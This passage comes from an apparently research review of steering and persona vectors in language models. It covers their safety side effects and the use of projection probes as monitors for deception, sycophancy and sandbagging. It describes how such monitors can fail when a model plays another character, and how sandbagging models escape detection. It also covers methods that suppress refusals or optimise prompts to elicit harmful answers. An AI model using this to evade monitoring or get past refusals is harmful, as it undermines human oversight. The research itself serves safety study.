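With the sycophancy vector, the changes were mostly small and the tests gave conflicting results. HarmBench attacks on Llama succeeded more often, but Llama complied with 6.5% of unsafe XSTest requests instead of 8.5%. The largest deterioration was in Qwen2.5-14B, whose XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%, although Tang and colleagues single out Llama as the case where safety got worse. Each figure comes from a single training run, so changes of a few points could be noise.

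The audit ran no safety tests on subtraction, but research on other steering vectors suggests that steering a model while it writes can also affect refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that vectors made by contrastive activation addition changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, an effect that grew with model size. The vectors also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

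The original form of contrastive activation addition uses supplied answers rather than ones the model writes, so a model's reluctance to perform can't be the only reason a vector overlaps with refusal. Even a perfect performance of sycophancy might produce a vector that affects safety, because being agreeable and complying with requests may overlap inside the model.

Li and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from a vector restored only part of the lost safety. One explanation, from *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), is that refusal depends on several independent directions and the standard one may not be responsible for a given vector's damage. The paper's method tries to isolate the damaging part of the vector by searching for a change that restores refusals of harmful requests, keeps the intended effect and avoids extra refusals of harmless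 requests. This reliably restored safety in three models under seven kinds of jailbreak. If it also works on persona vectors, developers could repair some vectors that came from reluctant role-play.

### Projection as a detector

Mahadik and Skapars tested projection in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, mainly on Llama-3.2-3B. Besides their direction for deception, they made one for sycophancy by contrasting characters such as a yes-man and a flatterer with others such as a critic and a skeptic. They then projected the model's answers from five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets onto these directions. The directions generalized to these datasets to some extent without training on labelled examples.

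Mahadik and Skapars also trained probes on the projections, giving each probe only an answer's position along the three directions in which the characters varied most. For most pairs of datasets, a probe trained on one and tested on the other did better with these three numbers than with the full activations. It sometimes did worse on new examples from its own dataset. Discarding most of the activation probably removes details peculiar to one dataset, some of which help the probe on that dataset.

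The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes trained on one group did poorly on the other. Projection narrowed this gap but did not close it. A monitor that uses a single sycophancy vector could therefore miss one form of the trait.

### The same trait in another character

Researchers usually extract a trait vector from a model in its normal persona. But a monitor that uses the vector may have to work when a user has the model playing someone else, such as an unscrupulous banker. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tests whether the vector stays the same. The researchers prompted a model to adopt various personas and extracted the trait vectors again under each.

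The vector for a trait such as assertiveness had a different direction depending on which character the model was playing. These differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas. The vectors also differed in how they steered the model and how well they worked as probes. The researchers warn that probes and steering vectors may become less reliable as a model moves away from its usual assistant persona, which is when monitoring matters most.

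More faithful role-play can't solve this problem. A model might play an assertive assistant perfectly and still produce a vector that works for assertive assistants but not for assertive bankers. The vector for evil may be somewhat less affected, since the method already contrasts an evil character with a decent one, but it uses only those two characters.

A direction for truth can even reverse. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers gave a model a conversation in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. The model's representation of which claims were factual flipped depending on whose turn it was. The researchers attribute this to role-play rather than a change in the model's underlying knowledge. A monitor that checked statements against such a direction could label the same claim true on one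 turn and false on another.

Gilg and colleagues found something similar for preferences. They trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B's preferences as its normal assistant self, then used it to predict the preferences of an evil character the model was playing. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions correlated at 0.243 with the evil character's preferences. The probe therefore partly tracked the preferences of whichever character the model was playing. The effect of steering also depended on the character, since adding the probe's direction made the evil character more evil but didn't measurably change how evil the normal assistant was.

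A high score from a monitor could therefore indicate a liking for helpful tasks in one conversation and for harmful ones in another. Preference is an extreme case, because preferences depend on who holds them. A vector for malice may be more stable, although the ICML paper suggests that it would still change somewhat.

A vector may depend on the task as well as the character. Subbiah and colleagues found that their style vectors carried over unevenly to emails and summaries, so they suggest that a vector may capture aspects of a trait that are specific to the extraction task.

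### Subtracting a character's predictions

Developers can also subtract an unwanted character without computing a vector. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, use contrastive decoding, which compares the model's next-token predictions under two system prompts:

p = softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z⁺ is the list of scores for every possible next token under the wanted prompt, z⁻ is the list under the other prompt, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. When α is 0, this is ordinary prompting. Larger values of α favour tokens that are more likely under the wanted prompt than under the other one. The model makes both predictions for each token, which roughly doubles the computation.

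In most of the tests, the other prompt asks for a helpful assistant, and the contrast then strengthens a weak performance. When told to play a student who is bad at maths, Qwen2.5-14B still solved 91% of a set of maths problems. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% with α at 1 and to 11% with α at 2. The higher setting also lowered its accuracy when it played a good student, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

Dong and colleagues also tried subtracting an unwanted character. They wanted assistants for one subject, such as medicine, to decline questions about anything else, so the prompt for the unwanted character described an overly helpful assistant who answers every question. With α at 3, Llama-3.1-8B declined 62.8% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 17.9%, and still accepted 96.2% of relevant ones. Results in other models were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B accepted more relevant questions but declined fewer off-topic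 ones.

An overly helpful assistant is an easy part for a chatbot. If the unwanted character is evil, the model may refuse to play it, and its refusal is then what the formula subtracts. Dong and colleagues didn't test this, because their aim was to steer towards a persona, so what follows is an argument and not a finding. Suppose the user asks about the lost wallet, and the answer can begin with "Keep", "Return" or "Sorry". With invented scores and α at 1, the formula gives these results:

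| First word | Decent prompt | Evil prompt, if the model plays along | Result | Evil prompt, if the model refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep" | 1 | 5 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| "Return" | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| "Sorry" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

When the model plays the role, the contrast lowers the score of the evil answer from 1 to −3. When the model refuses, the contrast lowers the score of "Sorry" from 2 to −2 and leaves the score of the evil answer at 1. In that case, the contrast makes the model less likely to refuse without directly discouraging the evil answer.

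Unfiltered refusals cause the same weakness in a persona vector, but here the judge can't discard refusals beforehand, because the subtraction happens while the model is writing. The damage may be greatest in the first few words. Both predictions continue the same text, so once the answer has begun with sensible advice about the wallet, even the model with the evil prompt is less likely to break off and refuse.

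Some earlier research supports the argument. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that deliberately reduces refusals, to stop models from refusing to answer harmless questions. It compares predictions with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, treats the difference as a tendency to refuse, and subtracts it, which makes words such as "Sorry" less likely. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) notes that a fixed rule of this kind can't reduce excessive refusals and maintain safety at the same time.

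The method in *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) is closer to subtracting an evil character. It subtracts the predictions a model makes under a "reverse" prompt, which is meant to bring out bad answers. This made the models' answers safer, so the models of the time presumably followed the reverse prompts often enough. Leaving out the reverse prompt worked worst, and handwritten reverse prompts usually worked best, so the benefit seems to depend on getting the model to behave badly under the reverse prompt.

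A model with stronger safety training might not comply with any prompt a person would write. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) therefore trains the prompt, which is a set of numbers rather than words. The researchers optimise these numbers until the model gives harmful answers, which takes a few minutes on one GPU. They then subtract the predictions the model makes under that prompt.

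## What can replace role-play when the model will not perform?

Researchers can have the model read answers that someone else wrote, or fine-tune a copy of the model until it shows the trait readily. Neither method needs the original model to role-play, but each introduces a distortion. Activations from someone else's answers come from reading words that the model would not have written, while those from a fine-tuned copy can also reflect other effects of the training. For traits that a model refuses to perform, the evidence for using fine-tuned copies is stronger. Researchers have also learned vectors by optimisation, searched for prompts automatically and changed the model's weights.

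### Reading another writer's answers

Another model or a person can write the answers with and without the trait, and the target model then processes them as if they were its own. The other steps of the usual extraction stay the same. The target model can't refuse, because it isn't writing anything. It should still represent something about the character, because detecting cruelty in an answer, for example, helps predict the next word.

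Lu and colleagues partly tested this idea by running the base version of Gemma 2 27B on role-play answers that the chat version had written. The first three axes along which the roles differed had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two versions. Vectors for the same role matched even more closely, at above 0.99, but these seem to be average activations with nothing subtracted, so much of the match probably comes from the shared text. The axes are a better test because Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector before computing them.

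Reading text written by another version of the same model gave the base version role vectors that would have been hard to obtain through role-play. By contrast, the third-person descriptions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for base models still require the model to write. But the text was probably unusually familiar to the base version because it came from a version of the same model. The comparison also doesn't show how well vectors made this way steer the model.

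Unfamiliar text is a problem because a model's activations also reflect how expected each word is. Suppose one entry of the residual stream tracks malice and another tracks how unexpected the text is. If these entries average (4, 3) on evil answers by an outside writer and (0, 0) on the model's own decent answers, the difference is the vector (4, 3). Steering with it would also push the model towards its representation of unexpected text. If the outside writer supplies the decent answers too, the entries might average (0, 2) on those. The vector is then (4, 1), and its cosine with pure malice rises from 0.80 to 0.97. The same writer should therefore supply both the evil and the decent answers, although the model may still find the evil ones less expected.

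The vector may also represent the wording of the answers instead of the disposition behind them. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. Role-played answers can also contain explicit mentions of a trait, but borrowed text seems more prone to this problem, because the model reading it has no evidence of the trait except the words.

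Using text from another writer also makes the vector depend on how well that writer portrays the persona. If the writer plays every villain as a bully, the vector will represent bullying, even if the target model understands the text well. But researchers can choose the writer, and a person can write the manipulative answers that chat models tend to get wrong.

When a model performs the trait only occasionally, a few synthetic examples may be enough to supplement its real performances. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from very few real positive examples. Adding synthetic examples, written by a language model, helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. With between one and ten positive examples, using many negative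 examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. If persona vectors behave similarly, a researcher with five good performances should keep them and add a modest number of synthetic ones. The best proportions may differ, though, because a persona vector is a simpler calculation than a trained probe.

### Fine-tuning a copy of the model

The second method is to train a copy of the model on examples of the trait, extract the vector from the copy, and add it to the original. The two models have the same architecture and similar activations, so the copy's vector has a good chance of working in the original. The most direct evidence for this is that Zeng and colleagues transferred an evil vector to gpt-oss-20b, which had refused to role-play evil.

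In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) made a persona vector for unsafe advice in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to give unsafe advice, then had it read existing good and bad answers to the same medical questions instead of writing its own. At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for the bad and good answers and added it to the original model's activations. Steering at middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, both on medical questions and on other subjects, while steering at early and late layers had much less effect.

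This experiment used both a fine-tuned model and borrowed text, and it doesn't show how much each contributed. Every vector came from the fine-tuned copy, but the original model might have given an equally good one when run on the same answers, which would make the fine-tuning unnecessary. Comparing the two would need no further training. Mukherjee and colleagues steered only towards unsafe advice, although they also fine-tuned models for sycophancy.

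The main concern about fine-tuned sources is that the training may also change other things. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the models they came from. They ran each pair on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The difference revealed what the training was about, even though the text was unrelated to it. In one case, they added the difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

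How much of this bias enters a persona vector depends on what researchers subtract. Let a and c be the average activations for trait-showing and trait-free answers, and suppose the training adds the same bias b to both. Subtracting within the fine-tuned copy removes the bias:

(a + b) − (c + b) = a − c

Subtracting the original model's activations from the copy's would leave a constant bias towards medical subjects in the vector. Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted one set of the copy's activations from another, so this bias should mostly cancel.

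Other effects of the training won't cancel if they differ between good and bad answers. A copy trained on unsafe advice assigns high probability to unsafe answers, so the good answers may now be the less likely ones. Some of the bad medical answers reassure users who ought to see a doctor. The vector could therefore include a reassuring tone, which would be a poor guide to unsafe advice on extreme sports, where the danger is more likely to come from encouragement.

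Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduces the bias. In Minder and colleagues' tests on models trained to believe false facts, adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents reduced it substantially. But Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well. A researcher who uses this method to train a persona may likewise get a weaker trait.

The copy may also have learned something narrower than the intended trait. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how often models trained on one subject gave unsafe advice on another. They converted each rate to a probit, which is its position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The probits for the two subjects then fell close to a straight line:

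probit(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β × probit(rate on training subject)

For medical and do-it-yourself advice, one line fitted five models of different sizes and families well (R² = 0.97). Training only the first three layers gave a slope β of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. If unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself advice that started at 10% would rise to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one.

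Two copies can therefore give equally bad medical advice but differ in how unsafe they are in general. Testing a copy on other subjects before extracting a vector would reveal this difference. The difference may matter less for sycophancy, which spread to new subjects almost completely regardless of which layers were trained.

### Learning the vector by optimisation

Researchers can also train a vector instead of computing it by subtraction, so the model never has to write a reply that shows the trait. They start with pairs of replies, one to encourage and one to discourage, and adjust the vector until adding it makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely.

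Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, did this for the styles of 21 human maths tutors. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the tutors' replies, so that it wrote like an average tutor. Each pair then consisted of a real tutor's reply, t, and the model's average reply at the same point in the conversation, t̄. For one pair, the quantity they minimised is

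loss = −log σ(β[Δ(t) − Δ(t̄)])

Here Δ is how much the vector raises the log-probability of a reply, β is a constant set to 1, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A vector with no effect gives a loss of 0.693. The trained vector reached 0.543 on held-out conversations, so it modestly favoured the real replies.

In the middle of conversations, where most of the teaching happens, steering raised the similarity in meaning between the model's replies and the real tutor's from 0.385 to 0.426. A judge model chose the steered replies 58.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At the start of conversations, steering lowered similarity from 0.392 to 0.321. Lee and colleagues think this is because greetings are generic, so the vector exaggerates the tutor's style. They had no human raters and didn't compare steering with describing the tutor in a prompt.

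The vector may capture less about individual tutors than these results suggest. All the tutors share one direction and differ only in a coefficient that sets how far to move along it. The coefficients average 1 and typically differ from that by only about 11%, so steering changes the model's replies in nearly the same way for every tutor. Much of the improvement could come from making the replies more like a human tutor's in general. Lee and colleagues do find a pattern in the coefficients, with warm, step-by-step tutors at one end and brisk ones further along.

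Optimisation can also pick up features of the examples that are unrelated to the trait. At full strength, this vector made replies longer, because the loss sums log-probabilities over every token, which gives long replies more weight. Lee and colleagues used half strength for their examples. Averaging uses no loss, but it would also pick up a consistent difference in length. Still, trained vectors can work much better than averaged ones, as Heyman and Vandeputte found with the 8B Llama model. If the model refuses to perform a trait, the pairs would have to come from another writer, and Lee and colleagues' work on tutoring styles did not test this.

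### Searching for prompts

If a model refuses every prompt that a person writes, an automatic search might find one that works. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, developed such a search, but they used it to suppress traits. It starts from a direction v, which they made by subtracting average activations on labelled examples. It then changes a prompt of eight tokens, a token at a time, to increase

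f = −(e · v) / ‖e‖

Here e is the model's activation at the last token. A high value means the activation points away from the trait. A second term favours prompts to which the model assigns high probability. The search uses gradients to propose token swaps and keeps the best prompts after each round.

The table shows how often three models chose the sycophantic answer from two options. A model that neither favours nor opposes the user's view should score about 50%.

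| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Handwritten | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Search with the trait direction | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| Search with a random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

The search is a poor replacement for role-play because it needs a good trait direction to start with, and a random one gave almost no improvement. It could still improve a vector that researchers already have. For a trait the model shows by default, such as patience, the search might find a prompt that draws out the trait-free answers an ordinary suppressing prompt can't. Searching in the opposite direction might draw out a trait the model refuses to perform, but Saini and colleagues warn that such a search could also automate the discovery of jailbreaks.

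The prompts are often meaningless. One that reduced sycophancy in Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," and others mixed several languages with code. Such prompts could change the answers in many ways besides the trait. Starting the search from a sensible sentence gave more readable prompts, such as "Let's examine the process step by step", which reduced sycophancy to 59%.

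Some prompts also seem to work by exploiting the answer labels. The sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)", and Saini and colleagues found prompts containing the letter "b", which made the model more likely to choose the other label. A score of 50% can also mean that the model is choosing at random. On hallucination, the handwritten prompt did better than the searched ones in Qwen, with an error rate of 35% compared with about 41% for the searched prompts.

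### Changing the weights

Developers who only want to change a model's behaviour may not need an activation vector. *Editing models with task arithmetic* (2023) introduced task vectors, which are a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Adding a task vector to the original weights gives the model the fine-tuned behaviour, and subtracting it reduces that behaviour.

Weight changes and steering are closely related. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, so changing the weights by ΔW adds ΔWx to the output. In the simplest case, ΔW is made from two vectors, u and v, and the addition is

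ΔWx = (u · x)v

This is steering along v with a strength that depends on the input. The 2026 paper *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* shows that weight updates and activation shifts are equivalent to a first approximation, and derives the conditions under which steering can reproduce the effects of fine-tuning.

The approach extends to personality. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, weight changes trained for the high and low ends of each Big Five dimension shift the intended trait more than the others. Developers can scale, reverse or combine these changes, although large combined changes make the model less capable. A teacher model writes the initial training examples, so the target model can start learning a trait without first having to perform it.

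The training has side effects here too. A control version, trained not to vary on any of the five dimensions, still behaved differently from the original. When users wrongly challenged its answers, its rate of needless apologies changed almost as much as it did in the version trained to be agreeable. Subtracting the original weights from a trained model's weights would keep this side effect. Subtracting one trained model's weights from another's should remove much of it, because both models have been through the same process. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues do this for writing styles. They take the difference between the weights of models trained on opposite styles and add it to a base model at an adjustable strength.

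A monitor can't measure how far an answer's activations lie along a weight change, because a weight change isn't a direction in the activations. For detection, developers would still have to extract a vector from the changed model, which brings back the problems of a fine-tuned source.

### The alternatives compared

| Method | What it needs | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from another writer | A writer who can portray the trait | Lu and colleagues: base and chat models have similar role axes (cosines of 0.83 to 0.93) | The vector may reflect unfamiliar or revealing wording |
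| Fine-tuned copy | Examples of the trait and a training run | Mukherjee and colleagues: the vector makes the original model give unsafe advice | The vector may include other effects of the training |
| Optimised vector | Pairs of replies to encourage and discourage | Lee and colleagues: a judge prefers steered replies 58.7% of the time in mid-conversation | Training can exploit irrelevant features, such as length |
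| Searched prompt | A trait direction from labelled examples | Saini and colleagues: sycophantic choices fall to about 50% in two of three models | It can't supply the first direction, and the prompts are often meaningless |
| Weight change | A training run for each trait | *Editing models with task arithmetic*: weight differences can be added and reversed | Training has side effects, and there is no direction to monitor |
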